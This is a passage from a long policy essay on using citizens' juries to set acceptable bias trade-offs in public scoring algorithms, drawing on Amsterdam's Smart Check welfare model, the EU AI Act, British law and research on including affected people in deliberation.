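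Public input reduced a measured bias with no obvious drawback, which is encouraging. But participants did not choose how much bias to allow, and they did not know what the test would show. They voted alone, without witnesses or discussion. The team also looked for statements that groups with different opinions supported, so it left out some that divided people, such as those on whether the common good should come before individual liberty. That is reasonable for a list of shared principles, but a jury on bias has to settle this kind of disagreement.

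When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this project. In a similar exercise in 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from different countries with its own rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules. Each company decided which suggestions to adopt.

### When the setting needs another look

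A setting that meets the jury's conditions at launch may not meet them a year later. The bias in Amsterdam's model reversed between the tests and the live pilot. The Australian jurors seem to have expected such problems. They wanted continual evaluation of whether benefits outweigh harms, mandatory reporting of bad outcomes, and regular checks that an approved system still performs as well as ordinary care.

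The share of a model's flags that are wrong can change even if nobody changes the model. The hypothetical version of Smart Check wrongly flags 25% of Dutch applicants who should not be flagged and misses half of those who should be. With a base rate of 47%, about 36% of its flags on Dutch applicants are wrong. If the city introduces clearer forms, applicants make fewer mistakes, and the base rate falls to 20%, then out of 1,000 applicants the model correctly flags 100 of the 200 who warrant investigation and wrongly flags 200 of the other 800. Two-thirds of its flags are now wrong, and jurors who accepted the 36% figure might well object.

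The measure determines how easily the city can notice such changes. The city learns how many flags were wrong by investigating the flagged applications, and that is enough to calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share. The false positive rate also depends on how many unflagged applications had nothing wrong with them. To estimate that, the city would have to investigate a random sample of people the system had cleared. A jury that chooses the false positive rate should therefore decide whether those extra investigations are acceptable.

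Small samples can also produce false alarms. Suppose the city checks 400 applicants from each of two groups every quarter, none of whom should be flagged, and the true false positive rate is 25% for both groups. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than five percentage points in about one quarter in ten. If the alarm required a gap of that size in two successive quarters, chance would set it off only about 1% of the time, but a real problem would affect applicants for another three months.

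Not every alarm requires a new jury. If the gap has grown but engineers can restore the jury's setting, they should do so, since the jury has already said what it wants. A new sitting makes sense when the old verdict no longer settles the question:

| What has changed | Why the old verdict is not enough |
|---|---|
| Engineers can restore one limit only by breaking another | The jury did not say which limit should give way |
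| Closing the gap has become much more expensive | The cost is above the trade-off rate the jury accepted |
| A large gap has appeared for another group, as it did for parents in Amsterdam | The jury never considered that group |
| A flag now leads to a home visit instead of a phone call | The same error does more harm |
| An audit shows that the labels were wrong | The jury relied on false base rates |

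In the worked example, the juror accepted up to about 6.5 extra missed cases for each point by which the gap narrowed. If a later model could narrow the gap only by missing 15 more cases per point, engineers who made that trade would no longer be following the juror's wishes, even if the gap stayed within the original limit.

A review date, perhaps after two years, would also be sensible because public opinion can change while the error rates stay the same. The first jury could write the triggers into its verdict along with the limits. For the next sitting, the organisers could recall the original jurors, who know why they accepted the first setting, or draw new ones, who have no reason to defend it. A mixed panel would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the returning members do not dominate the discussion.

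## Who commissions the jury and who must act on its verdict

A jury can settle its limits, trade-off rate and review date and still change nothing. Amsterdam's Participation Council clearly opposed Smart Check in March 2022, but the city started its live pilot the following year anyway. The city could have ignored a citizens' jury just as easily, unless it had promised in advance to do more than listen.

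### Four degrees of authority

Suppose a jury decides that the false positive rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants must stay within five percentage points of each other, while the city's welfare department would rather allow 15. Which limit the engineers apply depends on the jury's authority. A public authority or a company could give it any of four degrees:

| Authority | Public authority | Company |
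|---|---|---|
| Advice | The department considers the verdict and can keep its own limit without explanation | The company does the same, and may not even publish the verdict |
| Duty to respond | The department must publish its answer by a set date, with reasons for anything it rejects | The company must do the same if it has promised to, or if a contract or regulator requires it |
| Default with override | The jury's limit applies unless the elected council votes for another and publishes its reasons | The jury's limit applies unless the board, or preferably a regulator, approves another and publishes the reasons |
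| Binding decision | The jury's limit applies until a new jury or a change in the law replaces it | The jury's limit applies for as long as a contract or licence requires it |

Replacing a duty to respond with a default makes the biggest difference, because it changes what happens when nobody acts. A department that only has to respond can keep its 15 points by writing a letter. If the jury's verdict is the default, the department must accept five points unless it persuades the elected council, in public, that the jury was wrong.

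The British government already has a duty to respond to parliamentary committees. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September, ministers had two months to answer. A vague explanation may be enough to satisfy such a duty, so a jury could ask for a separate answer to each recommendation, stating what will change in the model, when, and what error rates the city expects afterwards.

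Making the jury's verdict the default requires more careful design. If the welfare department could override the verdict with its own memo, the default would be little more than a duty to respond, so the power to override should go to people whose position the jury did not reject. If they don't override the verdict by a deadline, perhaps three months, the jury's limit should take effect. The verdict also has to be specific enough for the engineers to apply.

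A binding verdict is the hardest kind to arrange. Officials often cannot hand over a power the law has given them, so the legislature may have to pass a law first. A city council can promise to honour a verdict without a new law, but a later council can break the promise.

A company has even more freedom to change its mind, since no voters can remove its board. Wong's enforcement condition addresses this by giving public authorities the job of making companies comply. The obligation could come from a regulator or a customer. A city that buys a scoring system could write the jury's limit into the contract if the jury meets before the city signs. Otherwise, the jury might bind the city to a limit that only the supplier could meet, by retraining the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised a similar mismatch in Britain, where developers can pass liability to the organisations that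 use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm.

### Lafont's objection to binding juries

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks it would be undemocratic to give mini-publics binding power. She argues that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, summarise her argument that such bodies are a "shortcut" that requires everyone else to defer blindly to a few randomly selected people.

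People also defer to elected politicians, but they know roughly what a politician stands for and can vote against one who disappoints them. Jurors have no manifesto and don't face voters after the verdict. Even if jurors resemble the city at first, they no longer do once they have learned things and changed their minds, so their verdict can't be assumed to be the one the city would have reached.

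Suppose 18 of 25 jurors oppose Smart Check at the start, about the same proportion as in the city. Over several days, eight of them change their minds, and the jury approves the system by 15 votes to 10. Someone outside the jury who still opposes the system can see that 10 of the 18 jurors who started with her opinion kept it. The jury's initial resemblance to the city therefore gives her little reason to think she would have been persuaded. The arguments that changed the eight jurors' minds might give her a reason, but only if the jury publishes them and she has time to read them.

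Other theorists, among whom Petit and Oleart count Hélène Landemore, champion mini-publics as a way to empower ordinary citizens. Defenders can point out that a lottery gives power to people who would never run for office. Shao Ming Lee defends giving mini-publics binding powers, arguing that their members remain ordinary, accountable and connected to the wider public, and so can make legitimate decisions. Lee also accuses Lafont of a double standard for supporting judicial review and non-binding mini-publics, which Lee argues fail Lafont's own test of legitimacy. The charge seems fair at least for courts, since people have to obey a judge's ruling whether or not the reasoning convinces them.

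Without a jury, Amsterdam's residents were already deferring blindly to officials, who chose the fairness measure for Smart Check internally and published fewer reasons than a jury would. This weakens Lafont's objection as a defence of current practice, but it doesn't show that a jury should have the last word. The jury's verdict could instead take effect unless the elected council overrode it. This would meet much of the objection, because voters could still remove the people who make the final decision. The verdict would also have most of the practical force of a binding one, since councillors would have to disagree with it openly.

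### Whether AI needs its own democratic bodies

Another objection is that AI needs no special democratic process, because democracies already have parliaments, courts and regulators that can supervise, for example, an algorithm that screens welfare applications. According to *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (Lin, 2024), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich concluded that proposals to govern AI through direct and broad public participation were the wrong kind of response to algorithmic injustice.

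Lin replies that Himmelreich's argument concerns only one way of making AI more democratic. Lin distinguishes between wider access to AI, wider participation in building it, and democratic governance of it. Governance can work through existing institutions, direct participation, or deliberation by a representative group, such as a citizens' jury. An argument against mass participation therefore does not automatically apply to citizens' juries. Lin is still wary of the general slogan, and warns of "democracy washing", in which calling something democratic discourages people from examining what it does.

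*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) argues more directly for new democratic bodies. Professional groups, such as standards committees and groups of data scientists, tend to make the choices about fairness in AI, and most people are not qualified to join them. Governments can also make political decisions through purchases that look merely technical. By the time a court or regulator intervenes, some of the effects may be permanent. In Kentucky, officials withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social workers had already lost skills and much of their work remained automated.

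Bogiatzis-Gibbons also responds to the objection that public control would stifle innovation, arguing that the public does not have to guide every technical decision. Another objection is that new bodies would compete with parliaments and courts, or would not know enough to use their power well. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that deliberative bodies often get their legitimacy from a mandate in law, can have a limited purpose and lifetime, and can question experts, as long as the experts include people who disagree. Libertarians object that a company's system is its own property, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that many AI systems also depend on public subsidies, open-source software and other people's data.

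These replies answer the objection about competence better than the one about cost. An average jury costs about €67,000. A city with 40 scoring systems would spend about €2.7 million on a jury for each, which is more than Smart Check was supposed to save in a year. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that there should be few such bodies, and proposes a national citizens' assembly to set the purposes and values of AI, with further bodies for important sectors such as policing or social care. The 40 systems might then need only three or four juries. But the jurors in Coventry and Manchester wanted different things from different systems, so a general rule could fit some systems badly.

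Bogiatzis-Gibbons also proposes that the public choose values and experts choose metrics. This is sensible for most technical measures but difficult for bias because, as Smart Check showed, fairness to communities and fairness to each innocent applicant call for different measures. A jury that endorsed "fairness" without choosing between the two would leave the important choice to the engineers. Jurors do not need to know the formulas, but they have to say whom the measure should protect.

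### Two panels that agreed with official policy

A commissioning body can safely promise to follow a jury's verdict if it has secured the verdict it wants in advance. Petit and Oleart attended the sessions of two panels on European technology policy and believe something like this happened there. They call processes "citizenwashing" when they create an illusion of acting on people's behalf without seriously considering their input.

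The European Commission held the first panel in 2023. It brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends to discuss virtual worlds, the simulated environments that some companies call the metaverse. The Commission asked them what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", taking for granted that such worlds would be developed. It chose its panels' topics based on which policies it was already working on and which departments were willing to take part. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the panel, had lobbied for one on technology.

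The Commission's own staff provided more of the expert input than any other group, followed by academics and then by companies and consultants. At one session, the organisers played a Renault promotional video and presented no criticism of it. Experts briefly answered participants' questions at the end of the first weekend, alongside comic answers from a theatre troupe. On the last weekend, one participant still asked what the metaverse was.

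The panel made 23 recommendations, more than a quarter of which concerned research, innovation, development and jobs. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. The Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds three months later. According to Petit and Oleart, the Commission acknowledged the panel but used the recommendations mainly where they supported its own arguments.

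The Belgian government convened the second panel, in which 60 people discussed AI over three weekends in 2024. The organisers provided no briefing material at the start. They invited more than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consulting and business, but no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. The participants still voiced a good deal of criticism in the early sessions, so the organisers changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" it. The panel finished with nine broad messages, which emphasised Europe's ability to compete.

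Changing the witnesses because participants have become too critical is hard to defend. It might have been reasonable if the earlier speakers had been hostile to AI, but Petit and Oleart report that most had stressed its potential. The evidence that this kind of steering determined the recommendations is weaker, because there was no comparison panel with different experts and many Europeans might favour research and jobs without encouragement. Petit and Oleart are concerned that large technology companies had already influenced official policy, and that the panels then made it look like the public's choice. They accept that agreement with official policy is not a problem in itself.

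This makes uptake harder to measure. Suppose a jury makes 20 recommendations, 16 of which the city already planned to carry out. If the city carries out those 16 and one other, it can report that it adopted 85% of the recommendations, even though the jury changed the city's plans only once and the city rejected three of the four recommendations that asked for something new. To help show which recommendations changed its plans, the commissioning body could publish its preferred option before the jury meets. Jurors would probably need to know about it too, which might influence them, but they could challenge it more easily than if it were hidden.

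### Who appoints the organisers

Ireland has one of the strongest records of acting on its assemblies' recommendations, but the government keeps close control of the process. *Gatekeepers or Guardians* (Saintraint, 2026) studied how the country ran its Constitutional Convention and the five citizens' assemblies that followed, which together covered 18 topics. The Prime Minister appoints the chair and the secretary, who make the main decisions about how an assembly works. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the OECD's recommendation of a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority.

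Politics has also affected who sits on these bodies. The Constitutional Convention included politicians as well as randomly selected citizens. An independent member of parliament demanded that the next assembly consider abortion, in return for supporting a minority government. After abortion joined the agenda, the government dropped the politicians from that assembly.

Irish civil servants told Saintraint and a colleague that the public already trusts them to run important institutions, so there is nothing strange about their running an assembly. Their argument has some force, because the alternative is often a commercial firm, and the lobbying by Missions Publiques suggests that firms have interests of their own. Irish chairs and secretaries have also used their position to improve the assemblies by negotiating payment for members, opening some assemblies to non-citizen residents, and adding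 an advisory group of people with direct experience of the subject.

But none of this requires a government to convene an assembly. Irish law provides no independent way to start one, and the current government has not convened any. A permanent body would be harder to abandon, although Saintraint notes that permanent processes in Belgium still depend heavily on political will. For a jury on bias, the power not to convene it may matter more than the power to ignore its verdict, because a city could follow every verdict it received and still avoid asking about its most controversial system.

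In Amsterdam, the welfare department hoped to save money with Smart Check and had staff whose work depended on the project, so the department would have been a poor choice to write the jury's charge or pick its witnesses. The elected council could have commissioned the jury instead and appointed a separate team to run it. The council could also have set a rule for when a jury must meet, for example before any system that scores residents goes live.

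Someone independent would then have to check that the department kept its agreement. Bogiatzis-Gibbons models this on a proposal by the Chinese political thinker Sun Yat-sen for a separate branch of government with the power to audit officials and correct their mistakes. Taiwan's Control Yuan is a version of this. A similar body for AI could restrict a system or shut it down if the department broke the jury's limit. Few countries would change their constitutions to create such a branch, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can dismiss only for good cause.

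### Processes that AI companies commission

The problem is worse when a company consults the public about its own product. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a talk by Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. Chwalisz regards the experiments with public input by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as useful but sees three weaknesses: the companies set the agenda and often leave out important questions, the results do not bind them, and the processes fall short of established standards. Some took place only online, used narrow samples or excluded people who knew nothing about AI. Their effect was also unclear.

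The companies do report some changes, including Anthropic's principle on disability rights and OpenAI's revisions to its rules for models. A small change to a model that millions of people use could affect more people than a large change to a city's welfare system. But in both cases the company changed only the content of rules it was already writing. Neither company asked participants in these exercises whether it should release the model or who should have the power to write the model's rules.

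Chwalisz asks whether a process can ever provide genuine oversight of the organisation that commissions it. It probably can't if the organisation can also choose the question, interpret the answer and cancel the next meeting. A company can give up some of these powers and still fund the jury. It could let an outside body write the charge and publish the verdict, and state beforehand which settings the jury can change. The company could still end the arrangement when a verdict becomes expensive to follow, so a regulator's backing would be worth more than a stronger promise from the company.

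A company-run process can still be a good source of information about what people want. The danger lies in presenting it as permission.

### What a jury cannot authorise

A jury cannot make unlawful discrimination lawful, whatever its authority. European and British law broadly distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can usually justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, and the law often allows no justification.

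This means a jury on bias may have no option that protects the city from a discrimination claim. Suppose it tells the city to close the gap in false positive rates by using a threshold of 0.56 for Dutch applicants and 0.65 for everyone else. A Dutch applicant with a score of 0.60 would then face investigation, while a non-Dutch applicant with the same score would not. The Dutch applicant could argue that the city treated him worse because of his nationality, which looks like direct discrimination wherever the law protects nationality. But if the city keeps a single threshold, a non-Dutch applicant could cite the original model's error rates of 44% and 26% and claim indirect discrimination.

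Separate thresholds are therefore legally risky in Europe as well as in the United States, even when they are meant to help a disadvantaged group. Reweighting the training data also uses nationality to build the model, but it may be easier to defend because every applicant still faces the same model and threshold. Whether either method is lawful will depend on the country, the characteristic and the kind of decision.

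The law may also rule out some fairness measures. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that equality legislation can embody values that only certain measures satisfy, and that this is arguably already true in the EU. Organisers should therefore have a lawyer check the options before the jury meets and explain to the jurors why any are missing. They should not remove every option that carries some legal risk, since a cautious legal department could use this to narrow the choice to the option it prefers. It would also help if the jury ranked the options, so that the city would know what to do if a court rejected the first.

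A jury's vote is no defence in court, but its work might still be useful there. To justify indirect discrimination, the city has to show that its method was proportionate, and a public record of the alternatives and their effects could help it do so. But the record could count against the city if the jury recommended a less harmful option and the city rejected it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

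The EU's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on organisations that build or use "high-risk" systems, which include many used to make important decisions about people. One duty is to assess how a system might affect fundamental rights before first using it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain other systems, including some in banking and insurance.

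The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation must then send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if the facts change.

Article 27 requires organisations to identify the affected groups, but not to consult them. Under *Recital 96* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society "where appropriate", particularly in the public sector. A recital helps courts to interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. A city could therefore comply with Article 27 without consulting any welfare applicants or convening a jury.

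The duty also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed this part of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses Article 27 covers, which are listed in the Act's third annex, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October).

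The amendment does help with one practical problem. A city cannot check whether it is meeting a jury's limit on the gap between ethnic groups if it is not allowed to find out who belongs to which group. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

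The Act may also discourage changes to older systems. A high-risk system already on the market before the deadline gets a grace period, but the developer must comply with all the relevant rules if the design changes significantly. The developer would therefore have a reason to resist a jury's verdict that required a new design. Moving a threshold would probably cause less difficulty than rebuilding the model, though a regulator or court would have to decide which changes are significant.

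Article 27 could still be useful to a jury, because organisations that have to list the groups their system is likely to affect will have identified whom the jury's organisers should invite. If the assessment names single parents on benefits, it would be hard to justify a jury that had no single parents as members or witnesses.

### The British position

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its existing laws apply mainly when someone uses a system, and regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it, according to the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Computer Weekly reported from a committee hearing in February 2026 that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it.

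British public bodies have a general equality duty, which requires them to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics. The Equality and Human Rights Commission advises them to think about how this duty applies to automated processes, to be open about the technology and to keep it under constant review. The duty belongs to the public body itself, so a council could not meet it simply by pointing to a jury's vote, though it could use a jury to learn how a system affects different groups.

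The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the law is patchy and confused, and that the risks are especially serious for groups such as Black and minority ethnic people. It called for an AI bill and an independent regulator. Developers and users would both have to take steps to prevent harm, high-risk systems would need approval in advance, and the government would ban some uses after a public consultation.

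A mini-public could contribute to that consultation, but approval in advance would matter more for bias trade-offs. A regulator with this power could require a company to put the acceptable error rates to a jury, and then make compliance with the verdict a condition of approval. The company could not sell its product without meeting the jury's limit, even if its board disagreed. The committee's proposals do not go that far, but they would create an institution that could impose such a requirement.

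*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 formal recommendations, which ministers do not have to accept. Rijo also notes that the government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it had not introduced a dedicated bill.

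## Giving a voice to affected people who can be identified

If a regulator can enforce a jury's verdict, the jury has power over the people the system scores, so it matters a good deal whether any of them took part. Organisers can often identify and invite these people, because welfare departments, hospitals and courts keep records of their applicants, patients and defendants. Deciding what to invite them to do is harder.

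### Why an accurate mirror can fail them

Even a jury that matched Amsterdam's population exactly would have only one welfare recipient among its 25 members. A bigger panel would not improve recipients' position in a vote. Among 1,000 randomly chosen residents, about 37 would be recipients, and the other 963 could still outvote them. A panel that represented the city well could therefore accept errors that few of its members would ever suffer.

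In *Ideals of Inclusion in Deliberation*, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016) argue that the right mix of members depends on the forum's purpose. For forums that speak for a whole population, such as one on a city budget, they recommend a random sample that includes enough people from under-represented groups for them to be heard. They think it is often legitimate to give a disadvantaged group more seats than its share of the population when the forum deals with relations between one group and everyone else.

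There is a good case for giving benefit applicants extra seats on a jury that decides how often a city may wrongly investigate them, because that question is largely about how everyone else treats one group. But Karpowitz and Raphael also note that forums of this kind usually only advise, and that the link to the wider community becomes critical when a decision binds everyone. If a jury's verdict takes effect unless the elected council overrides it, other residents can reasonably ask why they have fewer seats.

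### When members of a group should represent it

A sympathetic juror or a social worker could speak up for benefit applicants without being one. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge examined when this is not enough. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, identified four situations in which a disadvantaged group gains from having its own members as representatives:

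- The group mistrusts outsiders, so its members communicate better with one of their own.
- Its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet worked out what the group wants on the issue. A representative then has to draw on experience.
- The group has a history of political subordination, so people may doubt that its members are able to rule.
- Members of the group see the political system as having little legitimacy.

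Mistrust and uncrystallised interests are reasons to expect a better discussion if members of the group take part. The other two reasons concern the group's standing and its attachment to the political system, both of which may improve regardless of the decision.

Smart Check fits the first two descriptions well. Dutch benefit applicants had good reason to be mistrustful after the childcare benefits affair, and probably few of them had a settled opinion on false positive rates. Kidney patients may differ, because patient organisations have had decades to work out what they want.

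In *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015), Mansbridge warns that this kind of representation can focus attention on people's backgrounds instead of their ability and desire to promote good policies. She later concluded, in *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), that the effort people put into such representation should vary with the need.

The number of affected people on a jury also matters. A lone welfare recipient may feel that she has to speak for all 35,000 in the city while everyone watches her for signs of what recipients are like. Karpowitz and Raphael therefore want a critical mass, meaning enough members of the group for its internal disagreements to come out, though they don't set a percentage. If two recipients disagree about home visits, the other jurors learn that recipients don't all share one view.

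### Extra seats

Giving a group more than its proportional share of seats is called oversampling. For Smart Check, the organisers might reserve eight of 25 seats for welfare recipients, enough to put two at each of four tables. They would write to a random sample of recipients from the department's records, draw the eight from those who accepted, and fill the other 17 seats from the rest of the city. An independent body should send the letters, with a promise that neither accepting nor refusing will affect anyone's benefits.

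This breaks the equal chance of selection that a lottery is supposed to provide. Take a city of 940,000 people with 35,000 recipients, and suppose that everyone who receives an invitation accepts. With *s* reserved seats on a jury of 25, a recipient's chance of serving is *s*/35,000 and anyone else's is (25 − *s*)/905,000:

| Reserved seats | Recipient's chance | Another resident's chance | Ratio |
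|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 37,600 | 1 in 37,600 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 11,700 | 1 in 41,100 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 53,200 | 12 |
| 13 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 75,400 | 28 |

With eight reserved seats, a recipient is 12 times as likely to serve as another resident. The other residents each lose little, since their chance was already tiny. The effect on the vote is more serious. If 90% of recipients and 40% of other residents would reject the model after deliberating, about 58% of the whole city would accept it. But on the jury, about seven of the eight recipients and seven of the other 17 members would vote against it, so the jury would reject it by 14 votes to 11.

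A statistician could correct for this by giving each recipient's vote a twelfth of the weight of anyone else's. That would restore equality across the city, but it would insult the recipients in the room. Publishing the two groups' votes separately would be better. The elected council would then know that recipients had rejected the model by seven to one while the others had accepted it by ten to seven, and would have to say which result it was following and why.

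A 2001 deliberative poll in Australia offers some evidence that extra seats for an affected group change the discussion. The poll was about reconciliation with Indigenous Australians, who made up only about 2.5% of the population. The organisers oversampled them and randomly assigned several Indigenous participants to each of about half the small groups. Support for reconciliation policies rose in all the groups, but significantly more in those with Indigenous members. The researchers credited the Indigenous participants' first-hand stories of disadvantage and views about what should be done.

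James Fishkin doubted that the oversampling had been necessary, because opinion had moved in the same direction in the other groups. Perhaps briefing papers and Indigenous experts would have been enough. Karpowitz and Raphael reply that a smaller shift is not equivalent to a larger one. They are right, but a larger shift does not necessarily reflect better judgement, since some participants may have found it awkward to disagree with the people at their table.

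Oversampling is unnecessary if the affected group and the panel are both large. At a 2007 deliberative poll in Bulgaria on the Roma minority, about a tenth of the roughly 255 participants were Roma, in line with their share of the population. This was enough to put Roma members in every small group, but citizens' juries are too small for this to work.

### A panel of affected people only

An affected-only panel goes further by excluding everyone else. The main argument for it is that people with little status often stay quiet in mixed groups, so their best arguments may never reach the wider debate. *Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) calls this approach "enclave deliberation" and tests it on a real decision.

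In 2006, more than 40 cities in Silicon Valley were planning a wireless internet network. Researchers recruited a panel of 12 people through about 80 social service agencies and community organisations. All 12 came from groups least likely to have fast internet at home, such as people on low incomes, older people and disabled people. Over three weekends the panel studied a briefing paper, questioned 11 experts from industry, government and community groups, and wrote recommendations by consensus.

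At the start, none of the panellists could correctly rank the United States among other rich countries for broadband use, but a month after the meetings three-quarters could. A comparison group of 15 similar people who did not deliberate hardly changed. Panellists also came to trust other people more and felt more qualified to take part in local politics.

These panellists noticed more disagreement as the weekends went on, and by the end all 12 could name an important difference of opinion. Critics of enclaves fear the opposite, that like-minded people will suppress their doubts and push each other to extremes. One of the panel's longest arguments was about whether poor households should get free internet access. Some members thought people would not value a free service or that it would be a worse one, while others considered it essential. They settled on a "free or discounted" service with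 the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price version. They also made recommendations on privacy, which the organisers had not put on the agenda.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small panel. The researchers did not assign people to the panel strictly at random and had no mixed panel for comparison, so we can't tell whether a mixed group would have done better or worse. Municipal internet access was also a new and fairly uncontroversial subject. People whom the city had wrongly investigated for fraud might find it harder to stay open-minded. Karpowitz and colleagues give the idea qualified support, which they describe as "two cheers".

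The cost would be roughly that of another jury. A bigger drawback is that officials can dismiss the result as one side's opinion. The Silicon Valley panel's task was to express the interests of people without good internet access, and none of its members spoke for taxpayers or telephone companies. Its recommendations were only advisory. Karpowitz and colleagues know of no forum in which disempowered people alone make binding policy, and expect that interest groups would try to pack such a forum with their own supporters.

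### Witnesses, and the risk of using people for what they know

Inviting affected people as witnesses is much cheaper. The organisers find a few applicants with different experiences, help them prepare, and pay them for an afternoon. The jury remains a fair sample of the city. But the witnesses have no vote, and they usually leave before the jurors start to compromise. The organisers also decide whose experience the jurors hear.

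Witnesses may also give more than they get. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus to describe four ways in which including marginalised people can exploit them for their knowledge. Applied to a welfare algorithm, they would look something like this:

- The city uses applicants' testimony to make the system run more smoothly, which helps the city more than the applicants. Amsterdam arguably did this when it used the Participation Council's criticism to improve a model that the council wanted to stop.
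- The jury accepts applicants as witnesses, then discounts what they say because they do not sound like reliable experts.
- Officials ask the same few applicants to explain poverty to every new committee, as if this were their job.
- The jury demands a kind of proof that applicants cannot supply. A woman who says that an investigator treated her with contempt may have to show, for each remark, that she did not misunderstand it.

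Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying people, taking them seriously and changing the standards by which officials judge their evidence. Pay is best suited to the problem of unpaid work, but it does little for a witness whose knowledge is used for a project she opposes. Telling her clearly, before she agrees to speak, what her testimony can change is a more important protection. If it can't change anything, Wielinga and Buijsman think it is unfair to ask for it.

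They also argue that affected people should be included even when this does not change the outcome, because being heard and taken seriously is part of being treated as an equal. They cite an experiment in which groups could discuss an algorithm's division of goods and change it. Participants considered the algorithm fairer afterwards, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. This supports their argument, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may simply have seen that no better division was available. The result is also a reason to be a little wary, because a city could use a pleasant discussion to make people feel better about a decision it had already taken.

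### Two linked bodies

The remaining option is to hold an affected-only panel and a citizens' jury, and to oblige one to answer the other. For Smart Check, it could work like this:

1. Twelve recent applicants, drawn by lot from the department's records, meet for two days. They hear the same evidence about error rates as the jury will. They then write down which harms matter most, what limits they want and what else should change.
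2. A jury of 25 residents meets, with no reserved seats. Two delegates from the panel present its demands and stay to answer questions.
3. The jury drafts a verdict and replies in writing to each demand. If it rejects one, it must say why.
4. The panel has a week to respond, and can propose changes.
5. The jury votes on those changes and then on the final verdict. The city publishes all the documents together.

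Suppose the panel asks for a gap of no more than five percentage points in false positive rates and a phone call before any home visit. The jury accepts the phone call but allows a gap of eight points, because a smaller one would leave more people with debts. The panel replies that most of its members would rather risk a debt than an investigation. The jurors had assumed the opposite, so they now have to decide whether their reason still holds.

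The Australian organisers did something similar, but without the duty to answer. Before the national poll, they held regional meetings of Indigenous people to identify policy options and prepare questions for the experts. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), these meetings also helped to design the poll's questions for the public.

| Design | Votes for affected people | Main advantage | Main cost |
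|---|---|---|---|
| Extra seats | 8 of 25 in the example | They are in the room throughout | The jury no longer mirrors the city, and they can still lose |
| Affected-only panel | All, but only on their own panel | They can work out their position without pressure from others | About the price of one jury, and a result that officials can call one-sided |
| Witnesses | None | Cheap, and the jury remains a fair sample | No influence after they have spoken |
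| Linked bodies | All on the panel, none on the final verdict except by chance | The majority has to answer their arguments | About twice the price of one jury, and more time |

For a system that can trigger home visits or detention, the linked design seems worth the money. It preserves the jury's claim to represent the city and gives affected people a text that the jury cannot quietly ignore. The jury could still give an empty reply, such as "we considered this carefully", so someone independent would have to judge whether the replies are good enough. For a minor system, a few extra seats would be more proportionate.

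### Are affected people too partial to judge?

One objection is that people with a stake in the result should not help decide it. Courts exclude jurors who know the defendant, and a benefit applicant might vote against any check, however fair. Karpowitz and colleagues trace this worry to the idea that citizens should seek the common good rather than defend their own interests.

They reply that separate deliberation is acceptable as one step in a wider discussion that brings the groups together. A group's position can also look extreme because the majority is wrong, as calls to abolish slavery did in the United States in the early 1800s. One could add that the other jurors are not impartial either. They pay for the welfare system and its errors rarely affect them, so they have a stake too, though a less visible one.

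The objection also depends on affected people all wanting the same thing, and some evidence suggests they don't. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked people in Austria to judge an algorithm that the public employment agency had developed but never put into use. It predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work, and counsellors would have used the scores to decide what support each person got. Eight groups of three to five people read explanations of the system, solved tasks about it and had ten minutes to decide together whether the agency should use it. Each member also voted privately before and after.

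| Type of group | Groups and members | Group decisions | Members privately in favour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant expertise, such as job counsellors | 4 groups, 16 people | All against | 2 of 16 |
| Job-seekers | 2 groups, 8 people | Both against | 4 of 8 |
| Other members of the public | 2 groups, 7 people | One for, one against | 5 of 7 |

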